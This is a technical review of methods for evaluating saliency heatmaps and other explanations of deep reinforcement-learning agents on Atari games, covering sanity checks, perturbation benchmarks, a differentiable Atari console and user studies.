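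The test with moved enemies is not very sensitive, however. Judging from the p-values, enemies 2 to 5 had little more than 100 measurements each, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.2. The figures for gradient maps are all exactly zero, including the p-values. A correlation of zero should have a p-value of 1, so the gradient-map calculation probably failed.

As with the Breakout wall, the researchers measured brightness, not whether the agent escaped. Tosch and colleagues had studied escape directly, but as far as they could tell, Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, apparently read from a table. Moving an enemy has no lasting effect, because at the next step it jumps to the next place in its loop. They therefore wrote three other ways for enemies to move: along the diagonal pattern described in popular accounts of the game, in random directions, or towards the player whenever it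 was in sight.

When Tosch and colleagues started all the enemies close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well because it used up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies, at the beginning of the game. Without jumps, it died quickly against every kind of enemy except those that followed the familiar loops. The researchers infer that the agent had memorized the enemies' paths more than it had learned to avoid enemies.

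If enemies always follow the same loops, an agent with something like a clock can avoid them without looking at them, and in a nearly deterministic game the displayed score could serve as that clock. This would explain why the score was bright in the heatmaps and why the enemies' brightness didn't depend on distance. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Exploratory, not explanatory

Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to explore an agent's behavior rather than to explain it. A map can suggest which part of the screen to alter, but any claim about that part's effect needs separate evidence. Their three cases fit this advice fairly well. The maps pointed to Amidar's score, which few people would have thought to change, and to an apparent enemy effect that mostly disappeared when tested.

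Caution about saliency maps has become standard advice. Saulières's survey lists 32 papers on saliency maps for reinforcement learning and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of how the maps are used. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the maps explain a decision from the current state alone and ignore other causes, such as the agent's plan, its current goal or outside events. The same review repeats the interpretation that an agent digging a tunnel attends to the top of the wall because its future rewards lie there, so the older style of claim persists despite the criticism.

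Some researchers responded by building the explanation into the agent. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* splits the agent into sub-agents, each learning from one component of the state tied to one part of the reward. These components are meant to be causes of the action by construction, so that nobody has to infer causes from a heatmap. Others worked on the heatmaps themselves. Huber and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had numerically compared how faithful different heatmaps are for these agents, and set out to do so.

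The most direct successors to the 2020 paper also change the game. Foley and colleagues had pointed out that testing the original Atari games would mean working out what each memory location stores. Delfosse and colleagues had done this for HackAtari by 2024, so researchers are no longer limited to three rewritten games. The HackAtari test that freezes the opponent in Pong is the kind of experiment the 2020 paper called for. Delfosse and colleagues argue that heatmaps are not enough to detect misaligned agents and that variations of the game are necessary. Beylier and colleagues quote the 7% figure and require a behavioural test as one of five parts of their procedure. Their recolouring test in Breakout had the control that the Amidar study lacks.

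Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, work on the drawing program $F$. They rebuilt the Atari console as two programs that support gradient calculation and whose memory and screen match a reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. The programs compute exact results when running the game forward and use a smooth approximation only when computing gradients. For example, they read a byte of memory as a weighted sum over all bytes, with a weight of 1 on the right byte and 0 on the rest, because this sum equals the byte and can be differentiated.

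With such a console, a researcher could continue a gradient from the pixels back to the variables in the game's memory and compare the result with what the program is known to do. Maier and colleagues demonstrate this only on the path from the joystick to the screen. Because the known mechanism is the console's and the network playing on it remains opaque, the comparison can show whether a method attributes pixels correctly to game variables, but it can't show why an agent pressed a button.

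Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 count, so it is hard to say how far practice has improved overall. Current tests are better than those of 2019, with more agents and proper controls, but they come largely from groups that specialize in testing. According to Maier and colleagues, surveys of the field still list objective evaluation against a known mechanism as an unmet need.

Two other papers evaluate their explanations without changing the game state. *ReShap* (2026) applies SHAP, a method that divides an output among the input features according to their average contribution, to agents in two Atari games and one other environment. It builds simpler policies from the results, compares their scores with those of the original agents, and reports how clear and trustworthy people find the simpler policies. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a causal graph of the agent's behaviour and checks how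 well the graph predicts what the agent does. It also includes a study of experts, which is too small for statistical comparison. A future version would let the experts edit the graph and simulate how the policy changes.

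## Numerical tests of whether a heatmap reflects the network

When an experiment on a game contradicts an explanation based on a heatmap, the heatmap may have misrepresented the network, or a person may have misread an accurate heatmap. Huber and colleagues make this point about Atrey and colleagues' experiments, and add that forming and checking such explanations by hand takes a lot of work. Numerical tests remove the human reader by calculating whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned, and whether the pixels it marks as important affect the output.

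### Replacing the learned weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check to run before relying on a heatmap method. If a heatmap explains what a network learned, it should change when an experimenter erases that learning. The check is needed because some popular methods produce heatmaps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any network.

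The check has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and recompute the heatmap for the same image.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows which layers a method depends on.

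Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare heatmaps. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two heatmaps rank the pixels, structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns, and a third measure correlates the directions of edges. They calculated the rank correlation both with and without the signs of the scores, and this choice can reverse the result.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
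|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Randomized network | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both maps rank the regions in the same order when signs are ignored, so their rank correlation is 1, but it falls to −0.8 when signs are included. A heatmap that shows only brightness would look almost the same for both networks, although the region that raises the output most in one network lowers it most in the other.

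Adebayo and colleagues ran the check on image classifiers. Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomized layers, as they should. So did maps from Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds up the channels. Guided backpropagation failed the check because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. It calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures.

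The integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, and the unsigned correlation stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients after only the last layer was randomized.

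The outline remains visible in the heatmap because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. The effect was especially strong for handwritten digits on a black background. Many Atari screens are also mostly black, so such a map would probably highlight the ball and paddles even for an untrained agent.

A method that fails the check can't show what a network has learned, at least on the kind of images tested. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a program that turned the network's weights into random speckle would pass easily even though its maps would explain nothing.

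### The result also depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method can fail the test because of the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network uses the digit and an untrained one may respond to it too. Their heatmaps would then agree even if both were accurate.

They therefore built tasks in which they knew the correct heatmap and expected an untrained network to give a different one. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case, and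 its maps for trained and untrained networks clearly differed.

Yona and Greenfeld present only example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. They conclude that the check may be too weak to rank methods, since guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass it on their tasks.

Their objection applies to Pong. An untrained convolutional network responds to contrast, and on Pong's black screen the only contrast comes from the ball, the paddles, the scores and the walls, which a good player also uses. A fairer test needs a game with at least one visible object that some agents have a reason to ignore.

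The two-ball Pong of Beylier and colleagues comes close to this, because the reward determines which ball matters. LRP maps almost completely separated 50 agents trained with a worthless second ball from 50 trained with a rewarded one, scoring 0.97 out of 1. The other heatmap methods showed the same preferred ball for each group. The second ball also moves differently in the two versions, because in one it passes through the opponent's paddle. This doesn't matter here, since either way the maps reflect what the agents learned.

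Beylier and colleagues also made the ball faster without changing how anything looks. In the LRP maps, the agent's own paddle then became much more relevant, eventually more so than the opponent's. This shift is plausible because a faster ball leaves less room for error. They trained only three agents per setting, but an edge detector could not have produced the change, since the game looked the same.

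### Gradient methods on agents

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, dispute the verdict on guided backpropagation for game-playing agents. They trained four kinds of agent on Breakout and Seaquest and compared six methods, including two of their own. They judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights appeared in most frames of a video. They found that guided backpropagation did best and that plain gradients were too noisy to be much use for debugging.

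Clear, stable highlights don't answer Adebayo and colleagues' criticism, because an edge detector would produce them too. The researchers found better evidence while debugging an agent that scored over 3,000 points, with nothing in its score to suggest a problem. Its network had separate streams for the value and the advantage, and guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream. The researchers traced these to two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams. The maps must have depended on the network to reveal the errors, though we can't tell whether another method would have done as well.

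### Deleting and inserting pixels

Researchers commonly use deletion to test whether the highlighted pixels matter, which the randomization check does not do. They cover the pixels a few at a time, in order of claimed importance, and record the network's output after each step. If the heatmap is right, the output drops quickly and the area under the output curve is small. Insertion starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the most important pixels first, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

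Suppose an agent's Q-value for a Breakout frame is 10, with 5 from the ball, 3 from the paddle, and 1 each from the displayed score and the bricks. Heatmap A ranks them in that order. Heatmap B ranks the displayed score first, then the bricks, the paddle and the ball.

| Regions covered or uncovered | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
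| 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Area under the curve (width 1) | 3.25 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 3.25 |

Tests of an agent's heatmap can measure changes in the game score. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the features an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent plays. They may also remove the unmarked features, which should make little difference if the explanation is accurate. Mott and colleagues ran this second type of test on the dark areas of their attention maps.

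The example assumes that the contributions add up and that a blank screen gives zero, which isn't true of real networks. A Breakout screen with scattered holes, or with a few bright dots on black, is also unlike any frame the agent saw in training. As with blurred frames, the output may change just because the image is strange.

Huber and colleagues found that some of their agents gave a fully covered screen a higher Q-value than the real one, while others gave it a strongly negative value. This interfered with a standard way of making the curves comparable, which rescales each to run from 0 to 1. If the real frame has a Q-value of 10 and the covered one 14, an output of 12 becomes (12 − 14)/(10 − 14) = 0.5, and an output of 16 becomes −0.5. The rescaling inverts the curve, so a map that raises the Q-value faster gets a lower score.

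### The benchmark of perturbation methods

Huber, Limmer and André's benchmark, first released in January 2021, covers five methods, all of which change the screen and record the effect.

| Method | What it changes | How it scores a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | A small square, painted in one colour | Drop in the chosen action's Q-value |
| Noise Sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues' blur) | A blurred circle | Half the squared change in all Q-values |
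| SARFA | A blurred or blackened circle | Change specific to the chosen action |
| RISE | Random parts of the screen, darkened by up to 3,000 random masks | Average Q-value, weighted by how visible each mask leaves the pixel |
| LIME | Random combinations of patches of similar pixels, painted black | Patch's weight in a simple model fitted to the Q-values |

LIME needs an algorithm to divide the screen into patches, and the researchers tried three (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC). They trained one DQN agent for each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man badly. Each test used 1,000 frames per game.

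To avoid adjusting the methods until the maps looked right, the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept those that did best on an insertion test with ten frames. They excluded settings that took more than three seconds per heatmap. Occlusion Sensitivity, for example, had a tuning score of 6.76 when it painted single pixels black, but this took 11 seconds, so they used squares of 2 × 2 pixels, which scored 2.33. The ranking therefore applies to methods limited to three seconds per heatmap.

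#### Results of the randomization check

Huber and colleagues randomized each agent's weights from the output layer down and used the same three types of similarity measure as Adebayo and colleagues. They compared the original map with both the new map and its sign-reversed version and kept the higher similarity, so a map in which only the signs had flipped would count as unchanged. Pairs of random maps scored between about 0.01 and 0.04, which is the baseline for no similarity.

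Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME's maps kept similar edges after randomization, probably because LIME uses the same patches for a given frame regardless of the network. LIME did well on the other two measures.

Noise Sensitivity was the exception, because randomizing the output layer barely changed its maps, even though this layer turns the network's hidden activations into a choice of action. The researchers tested two variants to find out why. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value made the maps depend much more on the weights. They concluded that the original score picks up a general disturbance in the outputs because it sums the changes across all actions.

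A short calculation makes this plausible. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let $W$ be the matrix of output weights for $n$ actions. The score is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert W \Delta h\rVert^2$. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \sigma^2\, \lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

which depends on the size of the hidden change and not on its direction. Different sets of output weights will therefore tend to give similar maps. The Q-value of a single action depends on the direction too, so its map changes with the weights. Many published heatmaps of Atari agents use this blur score, and for those made from a DQN the result is a reason to doubt that they explain the choice of action.

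#### Q-value or advantage

The insertion test uncovered 84 pixels at a time, so the full 84 × 84 frame took 84 steps. The researchers left out the deletion test because it is too similar to how these heatmaps are made.

They also had to choose which output to track, since a Q-value mixes the worth of the state with the worth of the action. They decided to run the test twice. For the state they used the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the real frame. For the action they used its advantage over the average of all $n$ actions:

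$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

With Q-values of 12, 11, 11 and 10, the first action has an advantage of 1. If uncovering the displayed score adds 3 to every Q-value, a heatmap that highlights the score does better on the Q-value test, even though the advantage is still 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods frequently highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. A player doesn't need the score to choose a move, though it is a good indication of how the game is going.

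The advantage is still an imperfect measure of the decision. With Q-values of 12, 11.9, 4 and 4, the chosen action's advantage is about 4.0. If the two lowest Q-values rise to 8, it falls to about 2.0, although the agent's choice and its margin over the runner-up stay the same.

#### The ranking

The researchers ran each test from a black screen and from a screen of random noise, for a total of four tests per game. The table shows the best method and the area under its curve, with the area for a randomly generated heatmap in brackets.

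| Game | Q-value, from black | Advantage, from black | Q-value, from noise | Advantage, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Random map 0.40 |
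| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | Random map 0.89 |

No method did well on all four tests. Huber and colleagues recommend Occlusion Sensitivity for the state's value and SARFA for the choice of action. RISE had the most even results across the tests but did much worse than those two on the tests where they did well. Noise Sensitivity never came first. In the last column, a random heatmap beat every real method in two of the four games.

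Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA had used black patches, so the researchers repeated the tests on Ms. Pac-Man with grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurred circles for SARFA.

| Heatmap and output | Insertion from black | Insertion from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches (Q-value) | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, grey patches (Q-value) | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| SARFA, black circles (advantage) | 1.70 | −0.74 |
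| SARFA, blurred circles (advantage) | 0.23 | 1.12 |

The ranking of the methods reverses when the colour used to cover pixels changes. A method does well when the test covers pixels in much the same way as the method did, so a high score partly measures that similarity. Grey probably matches noise because random brightness averages out to a mid-grey. The researchers avoided the deletion test because of the similarity between method and test, but the insertion test has the same problem.

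The areas also show the effect of unfamiliar images. Each Q-value curve ends at 1, the value for the real frame, so an average of 5.65 in Frostbite means that the agent typically gave partly uncovered screens several times the Q-value of the complete one. The winning map highlighted pixels that produce a high Q-value alone on a black screen, which may not be the pixels that matter when the whole scene is visible.

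### Two factors for choosing a method

Huber and colleagues recommend that researchers decide whether they want to explain the agent's estimate of the state's value or its choice of action, and that they alter the screen in a way that is meaningful in the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, painting a patch black effectively removes an object, because the background is black. SARFA with black circles can then show which objects mattered for the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares can show which mattered for the state's value, but neither method can identify what was most relevant in general.

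The advice seems sound, but the ranking behind it is less certain. The benchmark has one agent per game, so a difference between games might come from the particular agent. The scores also vary a lot between frames. For example, LIME's score of 7.48 in Breakout has a standard deviation of 9.6. The researchers tuned the methods on the same type of test they used to compare them. They note that other fidelity tests might give other results, and cite earlier work on image classifiers that found such tests unreliable and sensitive to how the experimenter covers the pixels.

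Unlike the chess experiment, the benchmark tests whether SARFA's maps reflect the network. SARFA passed the randomization check and ranked first on the advantage-from-black measure in three games.

Beylier and colleagues' 2025 comparison of LRP with three other methods is the nearest recent counterpart, though it doesn't rank methods by faithfulness. In the custom Pong, the other three methods gave more relevance than LRP to the agent's displayed score. The researchers suspect that these methods' blurrier maps spill over from the paddle onto the score when the paddle is near the top wall. Without a known correct answer, this comparison can show that the methods disagree but not which map is right.

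### A console with known workings

Researchers who study image classifiers can create a known correct answer for a heatmap by adding an artificial feature that the network must use. Huber and colleagues think this is hard to do for agents, because there is no fixed dataset to alter and it is unclear how the feature should affect an agent's long-term decisions. Maier and colleagues instead use a complicated system whose workings are fully known. Their idea comes from a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor that the Atari 2600 uses in a cheaper version. The methods produced plausible structure but did not reveal how the chip works.

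The researchers checked their two differentiable versions of the console, released in June 2026, by giving them the same joystick inputs as the reference emulator in each of the 64 games. All 128 bytes of memory and every pixel of the 210 × 160 screen matched the emulator's on every frame.

An exact copy of the console normally has no useful gradients, because its processor works in whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. Maier and colleagues calculate each such step both exactly and smoothly, and combine the two:

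$$\text{output} = \text{smooth} + \text{stop}(\text{exact} - \text{smooth})$$

Here "stop" means the gradient calculation treats the term in brackets as a constant. If the exact decision is 1 and the smooth version gives 0.82, the output is 0.82 + 0.18 = 1, while the gradient is the slope of the smooth curve. The gradient is therefore a substitute that depends on the chosen curve, and it almost vanishes if the curve is too steep.

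One test used a live scene from Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient from the screen back to the joystick was exactly zero, because the console places the cannon at a whole-numbered column and a tiny change to the joystick signal doesn't move it to the next one. A gradient heatmap would therefore have wrongly shown that the joystick has no effect on the screen.

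The researchers then let the cannon's position vary smoothly between columns. After that, the gradient for pushing right fell entirely on the cannon, at the edges that change when it moves. Working backward from a rightward movement of the cannon gave +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and zero for up and down, which matches the game's controls.

This demonstration covers one scene and one control, and the researchers already knew which quantity to smooth. It shows that researchers can check a gradient against the console's known wiring, and that an ordinary gradient can miss an obvious cause. Maier and colleagues say they do not rank heatmap methods or study a trained agent.

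Even with an agent attached, there would be no correct answer to compare with the gradient of its action with respect to the pixels, except in special cases such as Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels.

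## Whether heatmaps help people understand an agent

User studies test explanations on people, which numerical tests do not. Researchers show people an agent with and without an explanation, then ask them questions with known answers. Participants may have to pick out a faulty agent, predict a move, describe a strategy or rate their satisfaction. These tasks differ a good deal between studies, and so do the results.

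### Picking out the faulty agent

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of two Breakout agents, one that had learned to follow the planted hint pixels and a control agent that had to use the game itself. They answered multiple-choice questions, watched the same videos with heatmaps added, and answered again.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
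|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with heatmaps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The control agent received 11 votes without heatmaps and 18 with them, and five students couldn't tell either time. Without heatmaps, 67.7% of the students named the ball as the overfit agent's main source of information, and with heatmaps, the same percentage named the hint pixels.

It is harder to say how much of this change the heatmaps caused. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look might account for some of it. The paper also reports only totals, not how many students switched each way. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.016 in a sign test). If twelve switched to it and five away, the totals would be the same, but p would be about 0.14.

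The cue was also about as easy as possible, and the heatmap coloured it green, but 13 of the 31 students chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell.

Olson and colleagues tested people on a subtler flaw, using counterfactual images instead of heatmaps. One of their two Space Invaders agents could not see its own ship, but both had nearly equal average scores, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. Sixty people without machine-learning expertise played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was faulty. They then studied 20 screens, each with a counterfactual image and a highlighted difference, and noted which objects the agent seemed to use. After seeing a chart of their own answers, they guessed again.

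Half of the participants saw images from the generator, and the other half saw real frames chosen because the agent's hidden activations were similar but its action was different.

| Kind of image | Right agent, video only | Right agent, after the images | Right agent and exact flaw, after the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

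Nobody had identified the exact flaw from the videos. Random guessing would get both the agent and the flaw right 12.5% of the time, so the real frames barely helped. These frames often differed from the original screen in many ways, with aliens added or the ship moved, and people said they found them confusing. The fall from 19 to 14 is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The paper says in one passage that both kinds of image significantly helped people find the faulty agent, but its table contradicts this for the real frames.

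### Predicting the next move

Prediction is a harder test, because nobody can pass it by noticing one odd thing. Iyer and colleagues tested their heatmaps of whole objects by giving 40 people two tasks about a Ms. Pac-Man agent.

In the matching task, people watched a five-second clip and judged whether three heatmap frames came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. The paper also reports an area under the curve of 0.81, but that figure pools the answers of all 40 people, and individuals did considerably worse.

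In the prediction task, a clip stopped just before the agent had to choose a direction. Half the people then saw three ordinary screenshots and the other half saw the three matching heatmaps. The heatmap group correctly predicted 58.0% of the moves and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. This result is slightly better for the heatmaps than it sounds, because they left out the maze walls and the identity of the objects.

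A heatmap helped in one trial where Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down. She went down, but 75% of the screenshot group expected her to go for the cherry. The heatmap showed strong scores for the pellets below, and 60% of the people who saw it predicted "down". The heatmap group did better in two of the ten trials and the screenshot group in one, with p-values between 0.007 and 0.027. None of these differences would remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons, which requires 0.005, unless the reported values are already corrected.

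Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger study with 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack something in one of four quadrants at each turn. People saw one of four versions:

- the game alone
- the game with heatmaps
- the game with reward bars
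- the game with both

Reward bars split a Q-value into separate kinds of reward. In an invented example, attacking a fort has a Q-value of 50 (+120 for destroying an enemy and −70 for damage to friendly units), while attacking a tank has a Q-value of 20 (+30 and −10). The bars show that the agent prefers the fort even though it expects more damage to friendly units. The heatmaps came from changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friendly unit into an enemy, and recomputing each bar.

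At each of 14 turns, people predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and the explanation. They therefore had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations, whereas participants in Iyer and colleagues' study had a map of the moment they were predicting. None of the four groups improved over time or was best throughout. When the agent's choice went against intuition, as when it attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing.

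The group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy at three of the turns, and the group with no explanation had the highest. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At four other turns, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little.

### Describing a strategy

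Anderson and colleagues also asked people to describe how the agent made its decisions, and scored the answers against a list of concepts. The group that saw both heatmaps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). People who saw heatmaps also scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

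The bars showed, as no heatmap did, that the agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side, although the finished agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative. It expected these penalties because its learning algorithm had estimated the value of its behaviour during training, which included random moves that sometimes hit friends. Only eight people mentioned this mistaken expectation, and all eight had seen the bars. The researchers credit heatmaps with helping people notice that the agent behaves differently when it is about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen heatmaps, but about half of all participants had, so this split could easily be chance.

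Whatever kind of explanation is used, someone has to choose which of an agent's decisions to show. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm picks the moments where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For example, the gap is 0.2 in a corridor where the Q-values are 12, 11.9 and 11.8, and 10 next to a ghost where they are 12, 7 and 2, so the summary includes the ghost scene. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids scenes that resemble each other. In two experiments with 88 people in total, these summaries helped people more than randomly chosen scenes did in judging which of two Ms. Pac-Man agents played better. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that such studies mainly concern how good an agent seems, and instead examines whether summaries convey what an agent can't do.

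*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* tested summaries and heatmaps together on 133 people recruited online. The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the normal score, one only from eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. People saw five short scenes per agent, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without LRP heatmaps overlaid in green. They described each agent's strategy, selected the objects they thought mattered most to it, and judged which of two agents performed better.

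People who saw the chosen scenes did better on both kinds of task and were more satisfied. Adding heatmaps did not significantly improve performance in most cases, though the researchers found some evidence that the maps helped people see what information an agent relies on.

These heatmaps were harder to use than the ones in the strategy game. Anderson and colleagues' participants had a still picture and up to eight minutes per turn, while these maps ran over video at 30 frames per second. That may explain why the strategy-game study found a hint of a benefit and this one found mostly none, though the games and the heatmap methods also differed.

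Huber and colleagues then used a similar task to test counterfactual images from their GANterfactual-RL method. People saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scenes for each of three Pac-Man agents and could move a slider to turn each scene into its counterfactual. They earned a point for an agent if they selected the object its rewards had trained it to focus on and no others, though also selecting Pac-Man carried no penalty.

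| Group | People | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With images from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| With GANterfactual-RL images | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL beat both alternatives (p = 0.001 and p = 0.038), but the way participants were excluded may have biased the comparison. The researchers recruited about 30 people per group and excluded, among others, anyone who never looked at a counterfactual. That rule couldn't remove anyone from the group without counterfactuals, so it may have left more diligent people in the other two. The GANterfactual-RL group also had the most positive attitude to AI.

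Huber and colleagues report that their participants scored 50% of the maximum, compared with 37% for people who saw heatmaps in 2021 and 60% for people who saw reward bars. The reward-bar figure comes from *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), in which people watched five scenes per Pac-Man agent and described its strategy. I would not rank the methods by these scores, because the 2023 participants who saw only scenes scored 27%, well below the 2021 heatmap group, which suggests that the tasks were not equally hard.

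Better understanding of the agents did not help people choose between them. When Huber and colleagues asked which agent people would pick to earn more points or to survive longer, the three groups did about equally well. Choosing well requires knowing both the game and the agent. In Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can earn many points by eating blue ghosts, so the agent that survives longer does not always score more, although people often assume it does.

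### Satisfaction and understanding

People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to what they have understood. In Olson and colleagues' study, all 60 people said the explanations were useful, including the 16 who saw real frames and then failed to pick out the faulty agent.

The 2023 study shows the reverse. People shown only scenes rated their satisfaction 3.77 out of 5. People shown the older method's images understood the agents no worse but rated their satisfaction 3.20. Huber and colleagues report only that their own method did not raise satisfaction either, but their one-sided test for an increase gave p = 0.996, so the same test for a decrease would give about 0.004. The group given their method understood the agents best but was apparently less satisfied than the group given no explanations.

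Huber and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual images took effort to interpret, and some people complained about visual flaws in them. Ratings measure how an explanation felt to use. A clip of Pac-Man without any explanation is easy to watch, and viewers can believe the first account of the agent's behavior that comes to mind. A counterfactual may make them doubt that account without giving them a better one.

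This also limits newer evaluations that rely on ratings, such as those of the built-in clustering and *ReShap*, because people can give high ratings and still misunderstand the agent.

### Helpful and faithful are different properties

In the Space Invaders study, 27 of 30 people used images from Olson and colleagues' method to find the faulty agent, even though such images were mostly wrong about what would change an agent's action. In Huber and colleagues' later test, images from this method led the same two agents to the intended action less than a fifth of the time. With six possible actions, that is roughly what one would expect from images unrelated to the intended action. People could still find the faulty agent because the ship never moved in any of its images, and they only had to notice which object stayed the same. The images were right about the ship, which was the only thing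 the task tested.

If someone had painted the hint pixels green in the Breakout videos by hand, without running the network, the students would probably have given much the same answers. The maps in that experiment did come from the agent, but an improvement in people's judgement can't show this, because it depends only on whether the picture points to the right answer.

A faithful explanation can also fail to help. Reward bars show the agent's own numbers without approximation, but people who saw them along with heatmaps made the worst predictions at three turns because they had too much information to consider.

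### What the tasks leave untested

Across these studies, pictures helped people most when they had to identify a single object that an agent wrongly used or ignored. They helped less with understanding strategies, and heatmaps gave no overall advantage in predicting an agent's moves. But none of the heatmap studies included a group that saw misleading maps, such as ones from an untrained network, so it's unclear whether people learn from the content of a heatmap or just look more carefully at a screen when part of it is lit up.

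Researchers had also planted the flaws, and people usually knew from the question that there was something to find. Nobody had to discover an unknown fault or decide that a sound agent had none.

No one asked people to predict how an agent would cope with a changed game, either. Researchers could test this by showing people heatmaps of the Pong agent that uses its opponent's paddle to locate the ball, then asking what happens when the opponent stands still. Someone who understands the agent should expect it to lose, even though the game is easier.

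Participants in the user studies were mostly students and online workers, while the usual readers of these maps are researchers. According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers typically make maps for one trained agent in a few situations and then interpret them by eye. The user studies don't measure how often these interpretations are right.

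## Agents that act on named objects and concepts

Researchers can give an agent named inputs that people understand, such as "ball at column 90, row 80", instead of explaining a network that reads pixels. If every later step also uses named quantities, a reader can trace a decision from the ball's position to the joystick action without a heatmap.

### Reading objects from an Atari game

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) is software that runs an Atari game and lists the objects on the screen. The list gives each object's category, position, size and colour, and sometimes a further property such as orientation. The software can get this list in two ways.

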